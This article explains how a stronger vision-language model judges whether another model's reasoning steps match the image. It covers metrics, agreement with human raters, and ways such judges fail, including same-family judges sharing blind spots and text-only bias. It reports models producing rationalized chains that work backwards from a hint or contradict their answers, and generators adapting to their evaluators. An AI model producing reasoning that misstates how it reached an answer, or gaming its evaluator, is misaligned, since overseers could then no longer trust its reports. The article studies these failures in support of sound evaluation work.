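# Using a strong vision-language model to judge whether reasoning is faithful to the image: reliability, cost, access and alternatives

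## What does the judge model do, and why is a separate model used?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Many recent VLMs, when asked about a picture, write out a series of steps, called a *reasoning chain*, before they answer. Developers train models to do this by fine-tuning on example chains or by reinforcement learning. Writing out the steps improves performance on reasoning tasks and gives readers something to inspect. But some steps describe things the image does not show, such as a dog that isn't there or five particles where there are six. The usual way to find such steps is to give the image and the chain to a second, stronger VLM, the *judge*, which labels each step. The model that wrote the chain is the *generator*.

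*Journey Before Destination* (2025), by Uppaal, Htut and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and AWS AI Labs, describes the method in full. It appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of EACL, the European computational-linguistics conference.

### Why the final answer is not enough

The older practice was to measure how well a VLM sees by counting its correct answers to questions that depend on seeing the image properly. Uppaal and colleagues show that this can overstate or understate the model's perception. ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, sometimes misdescribed an image and still picked the correct option. In another case it described the image correctly and then made a logical error. *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (2026), a study of visual reasoning in Turkish, reports the same two patterns.

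Uppaal and colleagues ran four 7-billion-parameter reasoning models on MMVP, a set of 300 perception questions. OpenVLThinker got the most answers right (50.7%) but also had the largest share of image-describing steps that the judge marked wrong (11.8%). MM-Eureka got the fewest answers right (30.7%) and had the smallest share of wrong steps (6.9%). Four models are too few to establish a trend, but in this test answer accuracy was a poor guide to how accurately the models described the image.

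Whether an answer is correct gives some information about the reasoning chain behind it. In *MM-THEBench* (2026), a benchmark for hallucinations in reasoning chains, hallucination rates stay below 15% for correct answers and exceed 30% for incorrect ones. But those rates cover errors of every kind, and perception errors alone are only weakly related to correctness. Accuracy is therefore a poor proxy for perception errors, the kind at issue here.

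Training for accuracy does not fix the problem either. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained a model on spatial questions, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting. It reached 65.2% accuracy, but over a quarter of the visual claims in its reasoning chains were inaccurate, and 26.1% of the chains contradicted the final answer. In one case the model reasoned toward "lamp" but answered "box".

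### Two meanings of "faithful"

Researchers use "faithfulness" for two different properties. A reasoning step has *visual faithfulness* if its claims are true of the image, while a whole chain of reasoning has *causal faithfulness* if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. The causal sense is older in work on explaining models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, and distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

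Either property can hold without the other. Suppose a generator mistakes a coat for a dog and reasons from the dog to its answer. The step is visually unfaithful, but the chain may still accurately record how the generator reached its answer. The reverse occurs in medical models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), one model trained by reinforcement learning on images described specific findings in radiology pictures, and in 69.6% of such responses on one benchmark, its answer stayed the same whatever image it received. Some of those findings may well have been in the scans. A judge would then correctly mark them faithful, although they had no influence on the answer.

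A judge given only the image and the text can assess visual faithfulness, which depends only on whether the two match. Causal faithfulness also depends on the generator's computation, which the judge never sees. Two generators could produce the same chain for the same image, one by working through the steps and the other by reaching the answer first and writing the steps afterwards. The judge would receive identical input in both cases, so it could not tell them apart. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that human readers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model, they would not need the explanation.

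*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of text-only models behaving like the second generator. In one, researchers added the hint "the answer is 4" to a trigonometry problem. The model wrote a multi-step derivation that ended at 4, but an analysis of its internal signals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

Researchers who want to test the causal property therefore have to intervene on something and watch what happens. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this with image editing. An editing model removes one object from a picture, say a backpack, and the VLM answers the same question about both versions. The size of the shift in its answer probabilities is

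$$\text{shift} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k^{\text{original}} - p_k^{\text{edited}}|,$$

where $k$ runs over the possible answers. The test then correlates this shift with whether the model's explanation mentions the object. If explanations tracked what moved the model, big shifts would go with mentions. Across eight open models the average correlation was 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other for chains written before the answer, where 0 would mean no relation at all. Explanations written after the answer did somewhat better, at 0.30 and 0.26. Even this is evidence about behaviour, and the authors do not offer it as proof of the model's internal reasoning path. It also takes an edited image, further runs of the generator and access to its answer probabilities, none of which a judge has.

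Reading the chain of reasoning is enough to catch some causal failures. Barez and colleagues describe a chain that computes the long side of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. A careful reader can see that the answer did not come from the steps as written. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a text-only benchmark, compares eleven ways of detecting causally unfaithful chains, including language-model judges. But a chain can be coherent and still leave out the shortcut that produced the answer. For that failure, Barez and colleagues list only methods that examine the model's internals.

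### The procedure, step by step

Uppaal and colleagues use their judge only to assess visual faithfulness. The judge is mostly Claude 4 Sonnet, a closed model, available only through its provider's service. They chose it after comparing several judges with human annotators. It receives the question, the image, the reasoning chain and a prompt of roughly 270 words.

1. It briefly describes the image. The purpose is to tie the later verdicts to the picture, so that the judge does not fall back on what such pictures usually contain.
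2. It splits the chain into steps. In practice a step is a sentence.
3. It gives each sentence a type. A *perception step* describes or interprets what the image shows. A *reasoning step* draws an inference that goes beyond direct description.
4. It labels each perception step faithful if the step accurately reflects the image, and unfaithful if the step misrepresents or contradicts it. Reasoning steps get no such label.

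The prompt includes instructions not to grade the final answer and to ignore grammar and formatting unless they change the meaning. The split in the third step is important because a sentence like "so the heavier object must be on the left" is an inference from earlier claims, and checking it against the picture would confuse errors in perceiving the image with errors in logic.

From the labels comes a single number, the Unfaithful Perception Rate (UPR):

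$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{number of unfaithful perception steps}}{\text{number of perception steps}}$$

Uppaal and colleagues compute the UPR over a whole dataset, so chains with more perception steps count for more. If one chain has two perception steps, one of them wrong, and another has eight, all correct, the pooled UPR is 1/10, or 10%, while the average of the two chains' separate rates is 25%. The UPR also doesn't count omissions, so a chain that ignores the one detail that mattered but describes everything else correctly gets the best possible score, 0.

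The paper includes a small worked case. The image shows two solutions with 40 mL of solvent each, and the question is which one contains more solute. ThinkLite-VL produced four sentences, which divide like this:

| Sentence | Content | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To answer, compare the number of solute particles in each solution | Reasoning |
| 2 | Solution A has 5 particles | Perception |
| 3 | Solution B has 4 particles | Perception |
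| 4 | A has more particles than B, so the answer is A | Reasoning |

The annotation records two perception steps, one of them unfaithful, so the UPR of this chain is 1/2, or 50%. The annotators entered only these totals, so the example does not show which count is wrong. The UPR is the same either way, but whether the answer is correct could depend on which count is wrong. The answer A is still correct if A really has 6 particles, but it is wrong if B really has 5, because the solutions are then equal.

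Sentence 4 shows how much the UPR depends on the type label. It repeats a comparison that one could check against the picture, so a stricter judge might label it perception. The chain would then have three perception steps, and its UPR would be 1/3 if the comparison holds and 2/3 if it doesn't. The 50% figure is also high because the chain has only two perception steps, so one unfaithful step is half of them. Uppaal and colleagues' human annotators read 300 chains and counted an average of a little over three perception steps per chain and 0.6 unfaithful ones, a pooled rate of about 18%.

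### What came before

Earlier checks for visual errors mostly covered objects. CHAIR (2018) measured how often image captions mentioned objects that were not in the picture, and POPE (2023) tested a model with questions about individual objects. These checks miss wrong counts, colours and spatial relations, and checking a caption this way requires a list of what is in the picture.

*FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) overcomes both limits. A language model first separates the *descriptive* parts of an answer, which need checking against the image, from the *analytical* parts, which don't. It then breaks the descriptive parts into atomic facts, the smallest claims that can be true or false separately ("there is a car", "the car is red"). Finally, a visual entailment model, which predicts whether an image supports a sentence, checks each fact. The overall score is the share of facts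 that pass. A sentence-level version is $1 - S_h/S$, where $S$ is the number of descriptive parts and $S_h$ is the number that contain a hallucination.

The UPR is equivalent to one minus that second formula, the sentence-level FaithScore, if perception steps replace descriptive parts and the score is pooled over a dataset instead of computed for one answer. Uppaal and colleagues evaluate reasoning chains, whereas FaithScore treats an answer as an unordered collection of facts. The steps in a chain are ordered, and an early misperception can cause errors in later steps. The newer method also uses one prompt to one general model, while FaithScore needs a pipeline of separate components, each with its own error rate. The best verifier that Jing and colleagues tried was right on about 85% of facts.

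Uppaal and colleagues prefer a general judge with no special training because it avoids collecting data and training a classifier for each task. They also suggest that a general model may generalize better to new kinds of image and question, but they do not compare their metric directly with FaithScore. Like FaithScore, the judge needs no reference answers, so it can run on any image that has a reasoning chain.

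A separate model does the labelling, even though the generator is also a VLM and already has the image. On the project page, Uppaal and colleagues explain that models tend to be overconfident about their own outputs and often repeat their hallucinations when asked to check them. For example, a generator that wrongly counted five particles when it wrote the chain will quite likely count five again. A separate model can make different mistakes, and a stronger one should make fewer.

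### Three uses for the verdicts

In the simplest use, someone runs a generator over a benchmark, then has the judge label all the reasoning chains and reports the UPR next to accuracy.

The judge can also act as a *detector* while the generator is still writing the chain, flagging an unfaithful step so that the generator can rewrite it. Uppaal and colleagues use Claude 3.7 Sonnet for this, with a different prompt. The detector stops at the first unfaithful sentence and counts an error only if the visual detail matters to the question. The measuring prompt doesn't have this relevance condition, so a sentence with a mistake about the background can pass the detector and still count as unfaithful in the UPR.

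The third use is as a training signal. Kancheti and colleagues have a VLM judge mark each visual sentence in a chain correct or incorrect, and use the share of correct sentences as a reward. Adding rewards for grounding and consistency to the reward for right answers worked badly, so they instead train for accuracy while requiring the average grounding and consistency scores to stay above set thresholds. They also apply the judge's reward only to chains with correct answers, because a model could otherwise be rewarded for careful descriptions that end in a wrong answer. The share of chains that contradict their own answer fell to 1.7%, grounding scores rose by 13%, and accuracy was higher than with ordinary training. The grounding gain deserves some caution because a judge's verdicts were used for both the reward and the measurement. *V-Rubrics* (2026) takes a related approach with Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B,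 a large judge that is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own hardware.

All of these uses need a strong second model, and training needs it throughout the run. Uppaal and colleagues list their detection approach's reliance on a strong external VLM as a limitation that "may limit accessibility". They mention three remedies. One is to use strong open models, which they regard as already shown to perform comparably to closed ones. They leave the other two, lighter detectors and self-checking by the generator, to future work.

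## How closely do judges agree with people?

Every UPR depends on the judge's labels, and the main evidence that those labels are right is one human study. Uppaal and colleagues drew 300 random questions from MMEvalPro, 100 from each of the three older benchmarks it combines: MMMU (expert-level questions from many disciplines), ScienceQA (science questions) and MathVista (mathematics with figures). ThinkLite-VL generated a reasoning chain for each question. Two people and four judge models then labelled the same chains. They were compared on how many perception steps each chain had and how many of those were unfaithful.

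Both human labelers were among the paper's authors. They knew the field and the definition of visual faithfulness, which probably made their labels more careful than those of hired annotators. But the same team wrote the judge's instructions and produced the labels used to test it, so some of the agreement may come from shared conventions about what counts as a perception step. All the reasoning chains came from a single generator.

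In the table, a score of 1 means a judge's counts rise and fall exactly with the human counts, and 0 means the two are unrelated. The last three columns break down the scores for unfaithful steps by benchmark.

| Judge | Perception steps | Unfaithful steps | MMMU | ScienceQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
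| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.82 or 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

The three stronger judges agree well with people about how many steps describe the image, but much less about how many of those descriptions are wrong, which is the number that matters for the UPR.

Claude 4 Sonnet has two entries for MMMU because the preprint is inconsistent. The table that compares judges gives 0.82, while the table that compares prompts gives 0.70 for the same judge and prompt. The two tables match on the other two benchmarks. In the first table, Claude 4 Sonnet's MMMU row is identical to Qwen's, including the perception score, so the most likely explanation is that the row was copied by mistake and 0.70 is the correct value. If so, Claude 4 Sonnet would rank third of the four judges on MMMU and ScienceQA, and first only on MathVista.

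Its overall lead is small, and I would not rely much on the order of the top three. Uppaal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but a standard approximation for 300 chains gives a range of about 0.63 to 0.74 for a score of 0.69. For a score of 0.70 on a single benchmark of 100 chains, the range is roughly 0.58 to 0.79.

The wording of the prompt made about as much difference as the choice among those three. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.66 on unfaithful steps with a plain description of the task. Asking it to describe the image first raised the score to 0.69, but also asking it to justify every label lowered the score to 0.65. Most of the gain from describing the image came on ScienceQA, where the score rose from 0.48 to 0.56. On MMMU it fell from 0.71 to 0.70. Uppaal and colleagues suspect that justifying each label made the task too complex. They also tried giving the judge the coordinates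 of objects in the image, but the software that located the objects made so many mistakes that they dropped the idea without a formal comparison. They chose the judge and the prompt using the same 300 chains as for the final score, so 0.69 is slightly optimistic.

### What the agreement score measures

The score is an intraclass correlation coefficient, in the version that statisticians write as ICC(3,1):

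$$\text{ICC}(3,1) = \frac{MS_{\text{chains}} - MS_{\text{error}}}{MS_{\text{chains}} + (k-1)\,MS_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of raters. $MS_{\text{chains}}$ is large when the raters' average count differs a lot from chain to chain. $MS_{\text{error}}$ is the disagreement that remains after subtracting each rater's own overall average. With two raters, whose counts are $x$ and $y$, the formula reduces to

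$$\text{ICC}(3,1) = \frac{2\,\text{cov}(x,y)}{\text{var}(x)+\text{var}(y)}.$$

Uppaal and colleagues prefer this to Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement on categories, because the ICC takes account of how far apart two ratings are. Counts of 3 and 4 are closer than counts of 0 and 4. That is reasonable for counts, but a count discards information, and some quite bad judges would get good scores. Suppose a person finds 0, 2 and 4 unfaithful steps in three chains:

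| Hypothetical judge | Judge's counts | ICC(3,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the right number of steps, but always the wrong ones | 0, 2, 4 | 1.00 |
| Always counts one too many | 1, 3, 5 | 1.00 |
| Finds exactly half the errors | 0, 1, 2 | 0.80 |

The first judge never agrees with the person that a step is unfaithful. The second would badly distort a UPR, because one extra flag per chain would raise the human annotators' rate from 18% to 48%. The third judge misses half of all errors but still has a higher overall score than any of the four real judges.

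Other versions of the ICC do penalise a constant offset. The absolute-agreement version gives 0.89 instead of 1 for the judge that counts one too many. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing all three single-score versions, because a gap between the consistency version, ICC(3,1), and the absolute-agreement version reveals a systematic bias. Uppaal and colleagues report only the consistency version and give average counts for the annotators but not for the judges, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether the judges flag too much or too little.

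They treat scores above 0.6 as acceptable and cite a guideline by Koo and Li (2016). *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* lists that guideline's bands as poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, good from 0.75 to 0.9 and excellent above 0.9, so 0.69 is moderate. The project page describes Claude 4 Sonnet as tracking human ratings "with high reliability", which fits its score for counting perception steps but not its score for counting unfaithful ones.

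The paper doesn't report how well the two annotators agreed with each other. A judge at 0.69 is about as good as a second person if the annotators agreed at 0.70, but clearly worse if they agreed at 0.95. Their averages don't settle this. Both found 0.6 unfaithful steps per chain, but two people can have the same average and disagree about most individual chains. The paper also doesn't make clear whether it compared the judge with each annotator separately or calculated one ICC for all three raters. An ICC for three raters averages over all three pairs, so the judge's score would then include the annotators' agreement with each other.

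### Noticing an error and locating it

The hypothetical judge that flags the right number of wrong steps is an extreme case, but text-only research has found a milder form of the same problem. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, started from 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step. For each one, a language model rewrote a single step in the middle so that it still sounded plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. The researchers therefore knew exactly where every error was. (They call the property they test "causality", but it concerns whether a step follows logically, and not whether the chain reflects the model's internal computation.)

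They gave three judges the whole altered chain and asked where the error was. They then gave the same judges the original, correct chains.

| Judge | Reported an error in an altered chain | Named the right step | Reported an error in a correct chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |

Each judge detected an error in about nine out of ten altered chains, but identified the right step in only 56% to 68% of them. When a judge reported an error, its guess was within two steps of the true position 76% to 81% of the time. On average, the guesses were 0.4 to 1.2 steps too early, perhaps because the judges stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

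The last column is more worrying because it means that much of the judges' apparent skill at noticing errors came from how readily they reported them. The judges did better when Mittal and Arike showed them one step with the steps before it and asked only whether it followed. In this format, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 11.4% of correct steps and o4-mini 10.4%, but DeepSeek-V3.1 still flagged 29.6%. The three judges caught between 83% and 95% of the altered steps.

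In the repair method of Uppaal and colleagues, the detector has to find the first unfaithful sentence. If it picks a sentence after the real error, the method keeps the error and doesn't check it again. If it picks a sentence before the error, the generator rewrites that correct sentence and everything after it, which may or may not remove the error. Picking too early is therefore less harmful than picking too late, although it wastes a rewrite.

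The percentages for mathematics may not apply to images. A judge can compare a perception step with the picture without following the argument, which could make errors easier to locate. But o4-mini did best on steps full of mathematical symbols and worse on steps in ordinary language, and descriptions of images are mostly in ordinary language. Mittal and Arike also used only one prompt for each task, and a better prompt might close some of the gap. Counts per chain, as in the study of visual faithfulness, can't show whether the percentages apply to images.

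### What rare errors do to a measured rate

False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of unfaithful steps that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of faithful steps that it does not flag. Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95 checks 1,000 perception steps, of which 100 are unfaithful. It flags 80 of the unfaithful steps and 5% of the 900 faithful ones, which is another 45. The measured rate of unfaithful steps is therefore 12.5% instead of the true 10%, and only 80 of the 125 flags, or 64%, are right.

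The same judge does differently at other true rates:

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.0% | 80% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 25% |

When the true rate is 20%, the judge's misses and false alarms happen to cancel out, but when it is 2%, most of the judge's flags are wrong. If a developer improved a generator so that its true rate fell from 10% to 2%, a fivefold reduction, the rate this judge reports would fall by only about half.

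If the sensitivity and specificity are known, one can undo the distortion. The measured rate is the true rate times the sensitivity, plus the share of faithful steps times the false-alarm rate. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

In the example, this is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75, or 10%. The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen (1978), and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. People label a small sample, the *calibration set*, and the researcher estimates both properties from it. The paper adds a confidence interval and a way to choose which items people should label to make the interval as short as possible.

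That sample can be too small to estimate the judge's error rates precisely. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulates datasets of 2,000 items, of which 20, 100 or 200 (1%, 5% or 10%) have human labels. If one item in ten is an error, even 200 random labels contain only about 20 errors. A judge that catches 16 of those 20 has an estimated sensitivity of 0.80, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.92. When errors are rare, small mistakes in estimating specificity distort the corrected rate even more. In the example, estimating specificity as 0.93 instead of 0.95 changes the corrected rate from 10% to 7.5%, and estimating it as 0.97 changes it to 12.3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that small calibration sets can make both the corrected estimates and their intervals unstable.

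That paper also examines what happens when researchers calibrate a judge once and apply the result to several generators. Suppose the judge above catches 80% of one generator's errors but only 60% of another's, and both have a true error rate of 10%. The second generator's measured rate is 10.5%, and correcting it with the first generator's figures gives 7.3%. The second generator would then look more faithful only because the judge misses more of its errors. Calibrating separately for each generator avoids this, but the estimates can still be biased if the labelled responses differ from the ones the researcher wants to measure, and the paper's diagnostics wouldn't detect that.

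No one can apply the correction to the published UPRs, because it uses sensitivity and specificity, which require a label for each step, and the two annotators recorded only counts per chain. Their 300 chains contained roughly 1,000 perception steps, about 180 of them unfaithful, and labels for those steps would have made a decent calibration set. A team repeating the study could get one with almost no extra effort by recording which sentences the annotators marked.

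### Judges from the same family

Another number in the same paper looks much better than 0.69. Uppaal and colleagues compared several detectors on ThinkLite-VL's chains, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an F1 score of 97.8 on unfaithful steps, far above the others. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of errors flagged, which is the same as sensitivity):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

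But the labels used to score the flags came from Claude 4 Sonnet, the next model from the same company. An F1 of 97.8 means that the two Claude models flagged almost the same steps, but it doesn't measure how many of those steps were really unfaithful. If both models miss an error, the test counts the miss as a correct decision. The test data also covered only the first two steps of each chain, because labelled examples of later steps were too scarce.

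The example from the last section shows how large the difference could be. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and 64% of its flags right, a judge has a true F1 of 71. A detector that copied that judge perfectly would also have a true F1 of 71, yet would score 100 against the judge's labels. These are invented figures, and Claude 4 Sonnet may be much more accurate than that. The human study does give some reason for caution, because both Claude models agreed only moderately with people, at 0.66 and 0.69. (One can't subtract an ICC from an F1, so the size of the gap isn't known.)

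Models from the same family tend to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to grade other models' answers to questions with known solutions. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same wrong answer. The overestimate was especially large for models from the judge's own provider or family. The paper recommends calibrating against known answers for every pair of judge and model.

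When scoring quality, some judges also favour other models in their own family. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT judges did this even after the analysis controlled for how good the responses were, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Many of the effects were small, though large enough to change rankings when all the models score well. The control matters because, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out, a simple comparison can make a real difference in quality look like favouritism.

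All of this concerns text, but *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) draws a conclusion that applies to any judge: agreement between related models doesn't automatically count as independent verification. Agreement alone doesn't show whether both models worked out the answer, saw the test questions in training, or inherited the same habits from a shared training process.

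Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the open-weight judge in the human study, is also related to one of the models evaluated there. ThinkLite-VL's developers trained it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model in the same family as the judge. If the judge overlooks some of the errors that the smaller Qwen model makes, it will undercount them. ICC(3,1) is a weak test for such undercounting, since a judge that found exactly half of all errors would still score 0.80.

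### Why a repaired chain can look better than it is

Errors shared by two related models do the most harm when one model guides the repairs and the other measures the result. In the repair method, ThinkLite-VL rewrites a flagged sentence until Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepts it, up to a limit of three rewrites. Claude 4 Sonnet then labels the finished reasoning chain.

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 perception steps are unfaithful, and that both Claude models catch the same 80 and miss the same 20. This example ignores false alarms on correct steps. The 20 missed errors survive the repair, and the final count doesn't include them. If half of the generator's new sentences are also wrong, and the detector accepts 20% of wrong sentences and 95% of correct ones, then about 17% of the rewrites it accepts are wrong. Even if all 80 flagged sentences end with an accepted rewrite, about 14 of them still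 contain an error that the detector misses. The true error rate has fallen from 10% to 3.4%. If the second model has exactly the same blind spots, the measured rate has fallen from 8% to zero. A judge with the same sensitivity but unrelated blind spots would have reported about 2.7%.

The same thing can happen when a judge's verdicts are used as a reward in training. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training with little human feedback, that models and their evaluators may adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stalls or declines.

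On MMVP, a set of 300 perception questions, repair lowered ThinkLite-VL's measured UPR from 8.4% to 1.7%. Some of that fall is surely real, because the generator rewrites sentences that a capable model has judged wrong, but how much is unknown. Final-answer accuracy offers a partial check because it doesn't depend on any judge. ThinkLite-VL's accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%, or about 14 more correct answers. With OpenVLThinker as the generator, however, accuracy fell from 50.7% to 47.7% while measured UPR dropped from 11.8% to 2.3%. This doesn't prove that the repairs failed, since accuracy is a poor guide to perception errors. People could test the repairs directly by labeling repaired chains, but all 300 chains in the human study were unrepaired.

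## Does the judge check the image or only the text?

A person could find some errors in a reasoning chain without seeing the image, because a sentence may contradict an earlier one or describe something improbable. A judge might likewise mark a sentence as faithful because it reads well and sounds likely. If the chains with more visual errors also read worse, such a judge would still agree with people fairly often. An agreement score like the 0.69 in the human study therefore can't show how much the judge relied on the image.

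### Judging without the picture

The simplest check is to take the image away. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, using judges that pick the better of two answers to a question about an image. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o picked the answer that people preferred in 66.5% of pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. None of the six judges lost more than 3 percentage points of accuracy, and two did slightly better without the image. On VL-RewardBench, a harder benchmark, they lost about 2 to 4 points.

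Zou and colleagues attribute this to *informativeness bias*, a preference for the answer that adds more explanation, facts or examples, even when the image contradicts them. To measure it, they had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair from the text alone. People had preferred that answer in 68% of pairs. In the other 32% they had preferred the less informative one, which the researchers take to mean that correctness decided the matter. The bias is the difference in a judge's accuracy between the two groups:

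$$\text{bias} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{people prefer the more informative answer}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{people prefer the less informative answer}}$$

For GPT-4o, the difference is 59 points (85.3% − 26.3%). The 26.3% accuracy is far worse than a coin toss, but it has little effect on the overall figure because that group is small. When the researchers resampled the benchmark to make the two groups equal in size, the judges' accuracy dropped to around 55%.

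In one example, the judge compares two answers to a question about the name of a park. One answer is that the image doesn't show the name, and the other is an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge picks the invented name. When the same model is asked the question directly, it correctly replies that the name can't be determined from the image.

Longer answers tend to be more informative, but length explains only part of the effect. When the answers were nearly equal in length, GPT-4o's bias was still 44.6 points. GPT-4o also sorted the pairs, which could exaggerate its measured bias. However, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B also had biases of 40.6 and 52.9 points.

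These judges were told to consider helpfulness, depth and level of detail as well as accuracy, so some of the preference for fuller answers came from the prompt. Uppaal and colleagues don't ask for depth or detail in their prompt for labelling sentences, so the bias may be smaller there, but nobody seems to have measured it.

Zou and colleagues reduce the bias by having the judge first correct both answers against the image and merge them into one reference text, then compare the original answers with that text. This raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8% and its accuracy on the difficult group from 26.3% to 45.3%. When GPT-4o instead began by writing a caption, a step similar to the first one in Uppaal and colleagues' prompt, its overall accuracy was 65.8%. Captions often omit the details that the answers disagree about.

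### Black images and unrelated images

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models, including some that developers had trained specially as judges. Each model rated answers from 1 to 10, and then rated the same answers again after the researchers had replaced the image with a black rectangle or an unrelated picture. If $y$ is the original rating and $\hat{y}$ the new one, the score is the average of

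$$\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1},$$

the share of the possible drop that actually occurred. A fall from 9 to 5, for example, gives 4/8, or 0.5. The questions need the image, so a good judge should score close to 1.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.556 | 0.905 |
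| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B (specialised judge) | 0.238 | 0.452 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B (specialised judge) | 0.147 | 0.250 |
| Prometheus-Vision-13B (specialised judge) | 0.163 | 0.166 |
| Average over all models and settings | 0.287 | 0.516 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which came close to Claude 4 Sonnet in the human study, lowered its rating by only about a fifth of the possible rating when the answer described a completely different picture. This doesn't invalidate the human study, because rating a whole answer is a different task from labelling sentences, but it does show that judges with similar agreement scores can differ greatly in how they use an image.

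Training models specifically as judges didn't solve the problem, and neither did making them larger. LLaVA-Critic-72B did worse than the 7B version on both tests. Lee and colleagues also let three judges answer "not applicable", to check whether they were giving high ratings only because the prompt demanded a number. The judges did so for 7% to 26% of the samples, and the overall reliability scores on the remaining samples were slightly lower than before.

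Asking the judge to inspect the question, image and answer separately before rating helped some models. Average reliability across the benchmark's nine tests rose from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, but only from 0.647 to 0.653 for LLaVA-Critic-7B.

Tests like these can show that a judge ignores the image, but passing them is weak evidence that it reads the image correctly. A judge can notice that a picture is black or unrelated without being able to count the bars in a chart. An image can also move a judge's labels away from the meaning it shows. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) compared the labels that judges gave to sentences with and without a matching image. If a judge ignored the image, about half of its changed labels would move toward the meaning shown in the image. For six judges, fewer than 40% did.

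### Editing the image and planting an error

In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) test whether a judge notices one particular fact. Their audit, GroundJudge, starts from a correct reasoning chain and replaces one visual claim with a plausible false one. For example, if a chart has a bar at 40, the altered chain might say 60.

For the *grounded-error detection rate*, the judge scores both chains against the original chart. The rate is the share of cases in which the correct chain gets the better score.

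For the *Verdict Grounding Score* (VGS), the researchers keep the altered chain and redraw the bar at 60, so that the false claim becomes true. A judge that follows the image should change its verdict. Some verdicts change for no good reason, so the researchers also re-encode the original image without changing its content, and subtract the changes that this causes:

$$\text{VGS} = \Pr(\text{verdict changes after the edit}) - \Pr(\text{verdict changes after re-encoding})$$

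A judge that ignores the image has a VGS of 0. Its detection rate is at most 0.5 if the false claim sounds as likely as the true one, because the judge can only guess and ties count as misses.

But a judge that does look at the image can also have a low VGS. Suppose it reads the original bar as 40 and rejects the claim of 60. If it fails to perceive the edit and still reads 40, it rejects the claim again. Its verdict hasn't changed, just as if it had never looked, yet it would catch the same error on the original chart. Over 100 charts, with no changes after re-encoding, three invented judges might do as follows:

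| Hypothetical judge | Originals read correctly | Edited charts read correctly | VGS | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the image | – | – | 0 | 0.50 at most |
| Reads originals but misses most edits | 90 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Reads both | 90 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

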